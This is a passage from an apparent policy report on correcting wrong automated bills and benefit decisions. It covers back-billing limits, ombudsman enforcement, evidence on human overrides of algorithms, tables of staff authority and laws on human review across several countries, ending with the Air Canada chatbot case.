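The British limit helped a customer who had paid for electricity since 2015 without realising that the supplier had never set up the gas account. In 2021 the supplier demanded more than £2,000 and said the customer should have noticed. The Energy Ombudsman rejected that argument, limited the charge to 12 months and had the supplier remove £1,550 (*Mistake from supplier resulted in large unexpected gas bill*, 2022).

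Ohio's rule did much less for the Duke customers whose bills had omitted the cost of gas. WCPO's *About 15,000 Duke Energy customers saw a spike in their gas bills* reports that in July 2025 the company began collecting about $8 million in charges for the 12 months to August 2024. One couple's monthly bill nearly tripled to $540. Under the British rule, Duke could have charged for only the last month or two of that period. A settlement with consumer groups gave each customer a $75 credit and up to 24 months to pay without interest. In return, the regulator dropped a proposed fine of $1.45 million.

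A limit on charges for old usage also needs someone to apply it. After more than three years of estimated bills, Hydro One charged a woman C$21,771.31. Of this, C$8,373.58 was for usage more than two years old, and the company removed it only after the Ombudsman's staff intervened. Software could apply such a limit automatically, since it has the date of each charge. The company would only have to record whose fault the delay was.

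Back-billing limits don't help the customer in the worked example, who has paid too much and needs a refund. Hydro One's call centre staff said that customers who had overpaid might be able to get a refund, but only if they expressly asked for one. Otherwise the company left the money on the account as a credit.

### When the supplier cannot carry out an ombudsman's decision

In Britain, a customer can take a complaint to the Energy Ombudsman free of charge if the supplier has not resolved it within eight weeks, and the Ombudsman's decision binds the supplier. Tridens reports that the Ombudsman accepted 80,256 disputes in 2025, 56% of them about billing. Tridens also lists a rule from February 2026 under which customers automatically receive £40 for certain smart meter failures and suppliers must repair reported faults within 90 days. About 3.35 million smart meters were not working as smart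 meters in 2025, so those customers' bills relied on estimates or manual readings.

Even when a decision is binding, the supplier's staff and software still have to carry it out. ScottishPower had 28 days to carry out each decision, but some customers waited more than a year. In November 2014 Ofgem set it a target for clearing the overdue cases. ScottishPower missed the target and, as agreed with Ofgem, stopped actively selling to new household customers for 12 days in March 2015. It also began to write off bills and give free energy to some customers whose remedies it could not deliver in time.

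Writing off the bill was a sensible workaround, since a company that cannot recalculate an account may still be able to stop demanding the money. An organisation that automates its bills should therefore have a way to cancel a debt without relying on the billing software. Someone must still correct the account, or the next bill may be wrong too.

The Ontario Ombudsman had weaker formal powers, because he could only make recommendations. Hydro One accepted all 65 he made to it, but the provincial government went ahead with plans to end his oversight when it partly privatised the company. His office can no longer take complaints about Hydro One.

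Ohio customers depend heavily on the regulator. In January 2025, a county judge dismissed a proposed class action against Duke because the regulator had exclusive jurisdiction over such billing disputes. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio's *Unwrap our 2025 highlights* (2025) says that more than 50,000 people contacted the commission about utilities in the first ten months of that year, and that its staff helped 1,860 customers recover over $2.4 million. Those contacts covered many kinds of problem, so the figures do not show how many people with wrong bills got their money back.

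### How a customer's position compares with a benefit claimant's

A utility customer usually has better evidence than someone disputing a benefit debt. The customer can photograph the meter today, while people disputing Robodebt debts had to find payslips up to five years old. Where a 12-month limit on back-billing applies, a supplier that made the mistake cannot charge for usage more than 12 months old.

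Remedies can also be stronger for utility bills than for benefits. The British Energy Ombudsman can order a supplier to correct an account, while the Dutch National Ombudsman could only recommend compensation for the childcare benefit families. A regulator can also make a company lose income for its errors, as Missouri did by delaying Liberty's price increase. None of the benefit agencies in the earlier cases faced a similar loss for its mistakes.

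In some markets a dissatisfied customer can also change supplier, which a benefit claimant cannot do. Most of Hydro One's customers did not have this option, and leaving ScottishPower often brought another billing problem. Suppliers should send a final bill within six weeks of a customer's switch. In January 2015, 24% of ScottishPower's final bills were late, compared with under 1% before it changed systems. Some of the customers affected did not know that they were owed money.

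A utility customer can normally stop a direct debit, while a benefit agency can deduct a disputed debt before the claimant receives the money. The utility customer therefore has more control at first, but may lose heating or light by refusing to pay. Michelle Bruce avoided a second disconnection only by agreeing, with a legal aid lawyer's help, to a payment plan for bills she still did not trust.

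## Deciding which staff may override what

Many of the people in these cases would have had an answer within minutes if the first employee they reached could have changed the decision. In the invented benefits case, the call handler could have cancelled the €1,140 debt during the call. Organisations may withhold this power to save money, but they also have legitimate reasons.

### The case for limits

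Staff who use their own judgement can treat similar cases differently, as happened when Dutch agencies reduced fines. Persistent callers may do better than those with stronger cases, and people who never phone get nothing. Discretion also makes fraud and favouritism easier, since an employee who can cancel debts without a colleague's approval can cancel a relative's debt or take a bribe to cancel a stranger's.

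Honest staff can also do damage by replacing right decisions with wrong ones. Suppose software makes 100 decisions and 90 are right. Staff override 15, correcting six errors but making nine right decisions wrong. The number of right decisions falls to 90 + 6 − 9 = 87.

These staff are good at spotting errors. They caught six in 15 overrides, whereas picking 15 decisions at random would have caught one or two. Accuracy still falls because, where a decision is either right or wrong, overriding helps only if more than half of the overrides are correct. Better software makes this harder to achieve. If 98 of the 100 decisions are right, 15 overrides can fix at most two errors and must spoil at least 13 good decisions.

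The sum treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. If the six errors that staff corrected were false debts, and the nine decisions they spoiled were real debts that they wrongly cancelled, the overrides did more good than harm as long as a false debt is more than one and a half times as bad as a wrongly cancelled one. Most people would probably consider it even worse than that.

### Call screeners and bail judges

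It is hard to measure whether real staff correct more errors than they introduce, because nobody normally knows which outputs were wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made this measurement possible. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines the county's child-welfare hotline, where call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, software gave them a risk score between 1 and 20, based on the family's administrative records. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the software marked the case for mandatory investigation. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop such a case.

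For more than a year, the software sometimes read its inputs as zero and showed workers the wrong score. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done, using data on 11,802 reports.

- Workers investigated 66% of the cases marked mandatory, but 57% of those that the software had marked by mistake.
- Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest.
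- When social workers then visited, they opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that band.

The workers had not seen an explanation of the score, but they could open the underlying records and had learned the job before the software was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both facts helped, although they could not test this.

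The study has limits as evidence for overrides. A "correct" score here is the one the software should have produced, not a measure of the child's real danger. Workers were also much better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with accurate ones. Failing to catch inflated scores matters for benefits agencies, where a typical error is a false debt.

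Bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city did much worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant, and judges could override it for any reason. They did so in 18% of cases, including over half of those where it recommended detention.

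A judge who overrides may simply be more lenient than the algorithm's designers. The researchers therefore estimated how much misconduct, meaning missed court dates or new arrests, there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge. Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved, but the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could extrapolate from the judges who released the most people.

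On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding at random. In a survey, the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the skilled ones gave more to mental health, substance abuse and money, which the algorithm did not consider.

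Overrides therefore seem to work best when staff hold relevant facts that the software lacks or has wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues also separate diagnostic tasks, where someone could in principle find out the truth now, from predictions of how people will behave. Bail decisions depend on predictions. The call handler in the €1,140 case has a diagnostic task, because the tax number settles whether the spring wages belong to the caller. The bail results are weak evidence against letting him correct the record, but much better evidence against letting staff override software on a hunch about who will repay or who looks dishonest.

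### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to follow software despite available evidence that it is wrong. It can lead people to act on a bad recommendation, or to miss a problem because the software raised no alert. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews research in which the bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

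Other experiments have not found that people defer more to algorithms than to human experts. In one pair, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted the other evidence about that teacher, and they were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern researchers call selective adherence. Whether the advice came from software or a human expert made no significant difference.

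In *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a realistic mock system for predicting crime, Dutch police officers followed the system's recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. Such officers may reject a poor recommendation, but they are unlikely to correct a bias they share with the software. An agency that relies on individual overrides to prevent discrimination also needs to compare outcomes across groups.

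Chatbots give staff a written answer instead of a score, and early evidence shows that staff both reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. In a randomised experiment, caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles answered 49% of test questions correctly on their own. Suggestions from a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time raised this by 27 percentage points, to about 76%, so the caseworkers must have answered many questions wrongly even after seeing the right answer. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy on the easiest questions fell by two-thirds.

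Nava designed its assistive chatbot for caseworkers to cite its sources directly, so staff can at least check them if they have time. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that such a chatbot improved accuracy most in the hardest client scenarios, but that use tended to decline. An agency should therefore test how staff use a tool after the first months, as well as in a trial.

Advice can also make decisions more equal without removing anyone's authority. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial and concludes that generative AI may reduce differences between adjudicators. That would answer part of the equal-treatment objection, though adjudicators can agree on a wrong answer.

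The older findings only partly apply to these tools. The risk of following bad advice remains. The good results from Allegheny are less certain to carry over, because those workers had years of practice at deciding unaided, which someone who has always worked with a chatbot will not have.

### Who gets the blame

Green examined 41 policy documents that rely on human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies expect of them, and that promising this oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt software it should have improved or rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency can then blame the employee who failed to step in.

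In his example, police in Detroit arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The detective had been careless, but the police chief had chosen to use the system and had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time. The chief still blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said that facial recognition had not failed.

The title of Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes such employees, who take the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. They protect the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

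She applies the idea to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The designers had given the control room no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred from another tank that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters that set off the accident. Newspapers still blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the equipment would have kept the incident minor but for human failures. A call handler who signs a decision but cannot see the data behind it is in much the same position as those operators.

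Parts of this argument have good replies. The Allegheny workers did catch errors, as Green acknowledges, and much of his evidence concerns predictions, which are the hardest to check. Employees are also not always blamed. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail decisions made with and without algorithmic recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This fits the idea that judges felt safer from blame when the algorithm had recommended leniency. Following the software can thus protect people from blame, which leaves those who depart from it more exposed.

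None of these replies addresses Green's point about adoption. He wants agencies to show by experiment, before they adopt software, that staff can oversee it, and to submit that evidence for public approval. He does not want to remove people from decisions. Robodebt gained a manual step in 2017 but continued to raise debts by averaging income. An agency should at least have the experimental evidence before it tells the public that its staff have the final say.

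A Dutch city publishes a register of the algorithms it uses. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studied the entry on Avola, software that applies the legal rules on welfare eligibility. The entry states that caseworkers decide. A legal adviser from a civil society organisation pointed out that the entry could not show the conditions caseworkers work under. They might be short of time, and might have to write a report for quality staff whenever they depart from Avola's advice.

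That was a suggestion from one of the study's eight participants, none of whom was a caseworker, so it does not establish that the city imposes such a rule. The city's own impact assessment is more troubling, because the city cannot know whether its caseworkers catch Avola's errors if it does not count them. The assessment's answer to how the city measured those errors was that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

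A well-meant rule may require caseworkers to write a report if they disagree with an automated decision but let them agree with one click. Agreement then becomes the safe choice on a busy day. When a person has presented evidence, the caseworker should record a reason for accepting or rejecting it.

### A table of authority

A table of authority sets out who may override what, so that staff do not have to guess and managers cannot blame them afterwards for using a power they had. The table below is for a benefits agency or a utility. The amounts are examples, and an AI agent would need separate limits.

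| Decision | Who may place a hold | Who may correct it alone | Reason to record | Second signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt or bill with a wrong fact, such as the wrong person, date or meter reading | Any frontline employee, for 28 days | Frontline staff up to €1,500; specialists up to €10,000 | The wrong fact and the document that disproves it | Above €10,000 |
| Refund of money already taken | The same, for any further payments | Frontline staff up to €500, to the account on record | The payment and the correction behind it | Above €500, or for any new bank account |
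| Judgement about an excuse or hardship | Any frontline employee, for 28 days | Trained caseworkers up to €5,000 | The circumstances and the closest published example | Above €5,000 |
| Override that leaves the person worse off, such as a larger debt or a stopped payment | Any frontline employee, until the person has replied | Nobody | The evidence and the person's reply | Always, before the loss begins |
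| Same fault in several cases | Frontline staff for each case; the system owner for all | The system owner | The case numbers and the suspected cause | Before the process restarts |

Under this table, the call handler could place a hold when the woman phones, compare the tax numbers, cancel the €1,140 and record the employer's letter as his reason. He would still have to report the loose name match to the system owner. If she had no letter and asked for mercy because she was ill, he could place the hold but would pass the decision to a trained caseworker.

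The agency can work out a value limit from its own records. Suppose a second review costs €45 in staff time and would catch the 3% of frontline corrections that are wrong. The review saves more than it costs only when 3% of the debt exceeds €45, which means debts above €1,500. If the reviewer would catch only half of the wrong corrections, the figure rises to €3,000. Review also makes the caller wait, so the limit should if anything be higher.

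A limit on each correction does not stop fraud, because an employee could cancel a €6,000 debt in four parts. The limit should apply to each person's total over a year. Staff should not handle the cases of people they know, and someone outside the team should re-check a random sample of corrections, including small ones.

#### What a second signature adds

A second signature helps only if the signer examines the evidence. In the earlier example, staff made six good overrides and nine bad ones. A careful signer who approves five of the good ones and blocks six of the bad ones raises the number of correct decisions to 90 + 5 − 3 = 92. A signer who approves every override leaves it at 87, while one who rejects every override returns it to 90 but leaves the software's ten original errors uncorrected.

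Some supervisors who approve overrides lean towards the software. In US immigration detention, a risk tool stopped recommending release in June 2017. Officers then disagreed with its detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who chose release. In Allegheny, by contrast, workers dropped about a third of the cases marked mandatory, even though they needed approval to do so. According to Green, researchers still have to evaluate measures such as written reasons and supervisor approval, so an agency that introduces them should check how they affect its own decisions.

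He also cites evidence that people use algorithms better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing the software's suggestion. A signer could do the same by reading the evidence first. It would also help if the signer had no target for debts collected.

### Why a hold should need less authority than a loss

Under the rules in the table, the most junior employee may stop collection for a month, but nobody may increase a debt alone. This is because wrongly pausing collection costs much less than wrongly taking money. If the €1,140 debt is real, a 28-day hold costs the agency about €3.50 in interest at 4% a year. If the debt is false and the agency collects it, the woman loses €1,140 until someone refunds it. Even if being without the money harms her by only a tenth of that amount, or €114, the hold is worth placing when the chance that the debt is wrong is more than about 3%.

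Some people will abuse holds. A debtor could phone every month with a new complaint and never pay, so a second hold on the same debt should require new evidence or a specialist's agreement. Call handlers may place holds just to end unpleasant calls. A manager can detect this by counting holds per employee and checking a sample. Favouritism is less of a worry than with corrections, because an employee can give a friend only a month's delay.

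Hydro One found that holds cost more in bulk than one at a time, which is another reason to limit them to the disputed part of a bill.

The 28-day limit should apply to the agency too. If nobody has checked the debt by then, the hold should continue and the case should go to a supervisor. Otherwise the agency could resume collection by waiting out the 28 days.

The argument does not cover pauses that take money from the person. Stopping someone's benefit while an officer investigates looks like a hold to the agency, but the claimant loses the money at once. The Dutch benefits office and the Australian employment penalty system both stopped payments this way. Such a pause belongs in the fourth row of the table, with two signatures and a chance for the claimant to reply first.

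### Reading the override rate

The share of decisions that staff override, which managers will look at first, doesn't show on its own whether the table works. Suppose two offices each handle 1,000 decisions and each correctly overrides ten, so both report an override rate of 1%. In the first, the software made ten errors and staff fixed them all. In the second, it made 200 and staff missed 190.

A low override rate does not prove that staff are obedient either. Careful staff who check every case will rarely override good software, because they usually reach the same answer. Others may avoid the override button and influence the result earlier through the answers they enter, as Polish job counsellors did.

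Angelova and colleagues found that the best and worst bail judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, so the override rate is a poor measure of skill. A change in the rate can be just as uninformative. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but misconduct changed little.

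To learn more, the agency has to sample both accepted and overridden decisions and ask experienced staff to decide them again without seeing the software's answer or their colleague's. In the example of 100 decisions, this review would find errors in four of the 85 accepted decisions, or about 5%, and in nine of the 15 overrides, or 60%. The agency can also plant invented cases with known errors, which would repeat Allegheny's accidental test without putting a real family at risk.

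The agency should be slow to use the results to rank individuals. Even with about 610 cases per judge, the bail study's estimates were generally too imprecise to identify how well each judge performed. A caseworker with 20 overrides a year provides far less data. The results are more useful for changing the table. If re-checks confirm 95% of the corrections that rest on a document but only half of those that rest on a judgement about character, the agency can raise the value limit for document-based corrections and require a second signature for character-based ones.

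## What the law requires of human review

Someone who disputes an automated decision may have a legal right to ask for a human review. How much this helps depends on what the reviewer can do and whether a debt or benefit cut takes effect during the review. Most rules in force in December 2026 cover access to a reviewer. Fewer require that the reviewer can change the outcome, and very few suspend the decision until the review is finished.

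| Legal system | When a person can have human review | What power the reviewer must have | Whether the decision is on hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, data protection law | After a significant decision that software made alone, with exceptions | Authority to change the decision, according to regulators | Left to national law |
| EU, AI Act | No right to review, only to an explanation | Overseers need authority to override, from December 2027 | No |
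| UK | After a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Not stated in the Act | No |
| Australia | Where the law on the particular benefit provides it | Varies; aged-care assessors cannot replace the result | Only if the agency or tribunal orders it |
| Canada, federal agencies | Through existing appeal routes | A human must make the final decision in high-impact cases | Not under the directive |
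| US, federal agencies | After a decision based on high-impact AI, "when appropriate" | Not stated | Not under the guidance; some benefit laws require it |

### The GDPR and two court rulings

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations from making a decision about someone by automated means alone if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. The article doesn't specify these, although the GDPR's preamble mentions human intervention. Benefits agencies usually rely on a law, so the woman with the €1,140 debt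 would have to look in her own country's legislation for a right to a human reviewer.

Under 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities, a reviewer needs the authority and capability to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything new the affected person supplies. A call handler who can only add notes does not meet that standard. The authorities apply a similar test to the original decision, so an agency cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software proposes.

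Often one company calculates a score and another acts on it. In *SCHUFA* (December 2023), a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned that accepting this argument would leave the applicant unprotected, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score. It ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

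The ruling makes it harder for an organisation to defend an automated decision by pointing to a person who made it in name only. Polish job-centre clerks, for example, rejected fewer than 1 in 100 of the profiles their software produced, so a court might well have treated the profile as the decision. The ruling helps less where software only selects cases for staff to investigate, as the Dutch benefits office's risk model did.

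*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) concerned the explanation a person needs before contesting a decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she could require an intelligible account of how the assessment had used her data to reach its result. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. Such a counterfactual explanation is a poor way to find a wrong record, so someone in her position should also use the GDPR's separate right to a copy of the data. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

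Article 22 does not suspend a decision. Article 18 comes closer by letting a person who contests the accuracy of their data stop an organisation from using it until the organisation has checked it. However, the organisation may still use the data to pursue legal claims, and an agency collecting a debt would probably rely on that exception. Under the GDPR, the organisation has a month to answer a request and can extend this by two months in complex cases. In the invented case, the late fee arrived after nine days, before the organisation had to answer.

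National law therefore matters more for putting decisions on hold. In Germany, an objection to a benefit repayment demand normally suspends it, whereas under Dutch administrative law an objection does not suspend a decision unless a statute says it does.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

The AI Act regulates the design and use of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. Article 14 requires that people overseeing these systems be able to override them, and Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties fall on organisations and do not give someone wrongly told they owe a debt the right to have a person review the decision.

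The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the regulation's preamble on EUR-Lex, technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website, warns organisations not to treat the delay as a reprieve, because preparing a high-risk system takes several quarters.

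Systems on the market before the new date can remain exempt from these duties until their design changes significantly. The 2024 text of the Act gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make such systems comply. An old benefits system could therefore run for years before Article 14 applies to it.

Article 86 gives people a right to clear explanations of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even where a human made the decision using the system's output. The right appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, because the amended *Article 113* postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the rules that class a system as high-risk are in the postponed part, so an organisation could argue that no system is yet legally high-risk. Someone who wants an explanation now would be wise to cite *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*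 as well.

The Act would also not cover many of the failures in the earlier cases. Its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so Robodebt's averaging would probably fall outside it. Ordinary energy billing is not on the Act's high-risk list.

A narrower EU law, the revised Consumer Credit Directive, goes further for people who apply for loans. Since 20 November 2026, it has required national laws to let consumers request human intervention if a creditworthiness check involves automated processing, even if the check is not wholly automated. This removes much of the argument over how far a human took part. Consumers can ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

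### The UK test of meaningful human involvement

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with four new articles, in force since 5 February 2026. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions without fitting one of the old exceptions. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

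These safeguards apply only if the decision had no "meaningful human involvement". The Act does not fully define the phrase, but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. In its guidance on AI, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, expects reviewers to weigh the system's recommendation, consider other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it.

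An officer who approves 200 software-generated debts in an hour spends an average of 18 seconds on each, too little time to open a payslip. The agency would struggle to show that this review was meaningful, even if the officer could reject debts. It would have a good case if the officer spent ten minutes on each debt and rejected some after reading the records.

But if the agency shows that a human was meaningfully involved in the decision, these safeguards do not apply, and the person must rely on an ordinary complaint or appeal. The test for meaningful involvement applies to the original decision. The Act does not state that the person who later reviews it must be able to change the result. A right to contest would mean little without that power, but an organisation could still connect the person to someone who can only pass on a message. The new articles do not stop collection in the meantime.

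### Australia after the Royal Commission

The Robodebt Royal Commission made two recommendations on automation in general. It asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated services, with a clear path to review, plain-language explanations, and business rules and algorithms open to independent experts (Recommendation 17.1), and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions (Recommendation 17.2). Neither recommendation expressly included a power for frontline staff to override those decisions.

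In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that it promised only to consider acting on these two. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) records a public consultation from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025. In *AI Consumer safety priorities*, which Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) dates to 20 July 2026, the government was still promising to "develop a framework" and gave no date for a bill.

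Independent MPs Andrew Wilkie and Kate Chaney introduced their own bills. Wilkie's bill, from August 2025, would enact some of the Royal Commission's recommendations. Chaney's bill, from 7 September 2026, covers automated decisions across the federal government. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes a human override for high-risk decisions and a fast right to review. The bill also includes a public register of systems and audits by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, according to a summary on a site that tracks parliamentary business, OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was preparing its own safeguards, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). More than three years after the Royal Commission reported,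 Australia still had no general law on human review of automated decisions.

#### Aged care

Meanwhile, the government had largely removed an existing override. Assessors visit older people who apply for help at home and enter their findings in the Integrated Assessment Tool, whose algorithms set each person's funding level and priority. By 1 November 2025, official manuals instructed assessors not to override the funding level except in limited situations, such as a move to end-of-life care. HelloCare (2025) traces the instruction to the Aged Care Rules and describes experienced assessors who felt reduced to data entry.

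Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, an industry body, had collected more than 150 examples of wrong results from the tool. In mid-2026 the Senate passed a bill to let assessors overturn the tool's decisions, though the government voted against it. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the minister, Sam Rae, then promised his own mechanism for human oversight. The bill had not changed the law by 26 October, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that assessors still had no authority to replace the tool's decisions.

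EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises that report. The Ombudsman found that the health department had administered the system unreasonably and had not complied with two Robodebt recommendations, whose content matches 17.1 and 17.2. The Ombudsman called for a law allowing officials to replace the system's result with their own decision if the result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department only noted this recommendation. It defended standardisation as a way to share limited money fairly, and expected a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027.

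The department's argument about equal treatment deserves weight, and the Ombudsman did not test how often the tool is wrong. But Aged Care Guide reports that Peter Willcocks, a member of a panel that advises the government on aged care, sees a parallel with Robodebt because assessors cannot change the algorithm's result even when they disagree with it. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee also called in November for assessors to be able to override the result.

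Santow and Sacher (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, criticised a bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme for allowing automated decisions with few safeguards. They wanted the bill to specify which decisions are safe to automate.

In Australia, applying to the Administrative Review Tribunal does not suspend a decision, although the tribunal can order a stay. Section 131 of the Social Security (Administration) Act lets the Secretary continue a payment during an internal review, but only if the disputed decision depended on a person's discretion or opinion. A payment cut that software made by applying a fixed rule may therefore not qualify, even if the cut is doubtful.

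### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds most federal departments. Before using a system, a department must assess its likely impact on a scale from I to IV. At levels I and II, the software may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must take part at specified points and a human must make the final decision. The department must also explain the decision and tell people how to challenge it.

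The directive thus requires human review before the decision in the most serious cases, when correcting an error does the least damage. After the decision, it relies on existing appeal routes and does not put the decision on hold. Much also depends on how the department itself assesses the impact. It may rate a debt of a few hundred dollars as a moderate and reversible impact, although the debt could leave a poor family unable to pay its rent.

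In the United States, the current federal guidance is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must give the people affected timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and must not make the process needlessly hard to use. They had a year to comply or stop using the system, unless they obtained a waiver.

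The memorandum replaced one from 2024 that was more specific about human fallback and required agencies to let people opt out of AI in favour of a human where practicable. The current text has no such opt-out and does not require the person hearing an appeal to be able to reverse the decision.

Older American benefit law gives people much stronger rights to keep their benefits while they dispute a decision. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their benefits, since losing the money could leave them with nothing to live on during the dispute. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it declined to extend this right to disability benefits, which are not based on financial need. Under Medicaid rules, a person's services generally continue if they request a hearing before the cut takes effect, though the state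 may later recover the cost if they lose. These rights apply whether a clerk or a computer proposed the cut, so people do not have to show how automated the decision was.

### Reaching a person at a private company

Laws on customer service usually deal with access to a human. Spain's Law 10/2025 covers large companies and providers of basic services such as energy, water and telecoms. Customers can ask for a human, and companies may not rely on automated answering alone. They must respond to 95% of requests for personal attention within three minutes on average. The law has been in force since 28 December 2025, but companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt.

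A company could meet that target with call handlers who cannot correct anything, like the one in the invented benefits case. The time limit applies to how quickly a customer reaches a person, and a company trying to meet it cheaply may hire staff with less authority.

American proposals have a similar limit. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bill that two senators introduced in 2025, would require companies to disclose the use of AI and, on request, transfer customers to a human agent in the United States. It would not require that the agent have the power to correct an account. Since 2 August 2026, companies in the EU have had to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that this duty applies whatever the system's risk class. The duty does not require companies to offer a human agent.

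Some laws address the reviewer's power. Since September 2023, Quebec's private-sector privacy law has entitled people to present their observations on a fully automated decision to an employee "in a position to review the decision". California's privacy regulations will go further from 1 January 2027. Businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing or jobs, will generally have to either let consumers opt out or offer an appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision. Neither law covers a chatbot's wrong answer about an ordinary bill unless that answer counts as a decision.

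#### Air Canada's chatbot

A company can be liable under ordinary private law for a wrong answer from its chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. A page linked from the reply gave the real policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused his claim.

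Moffatt reached an Air Canada employee, who admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but offered him only a C$200 voucher instead of a refund. He took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal rejected this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), finding that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one page against another. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

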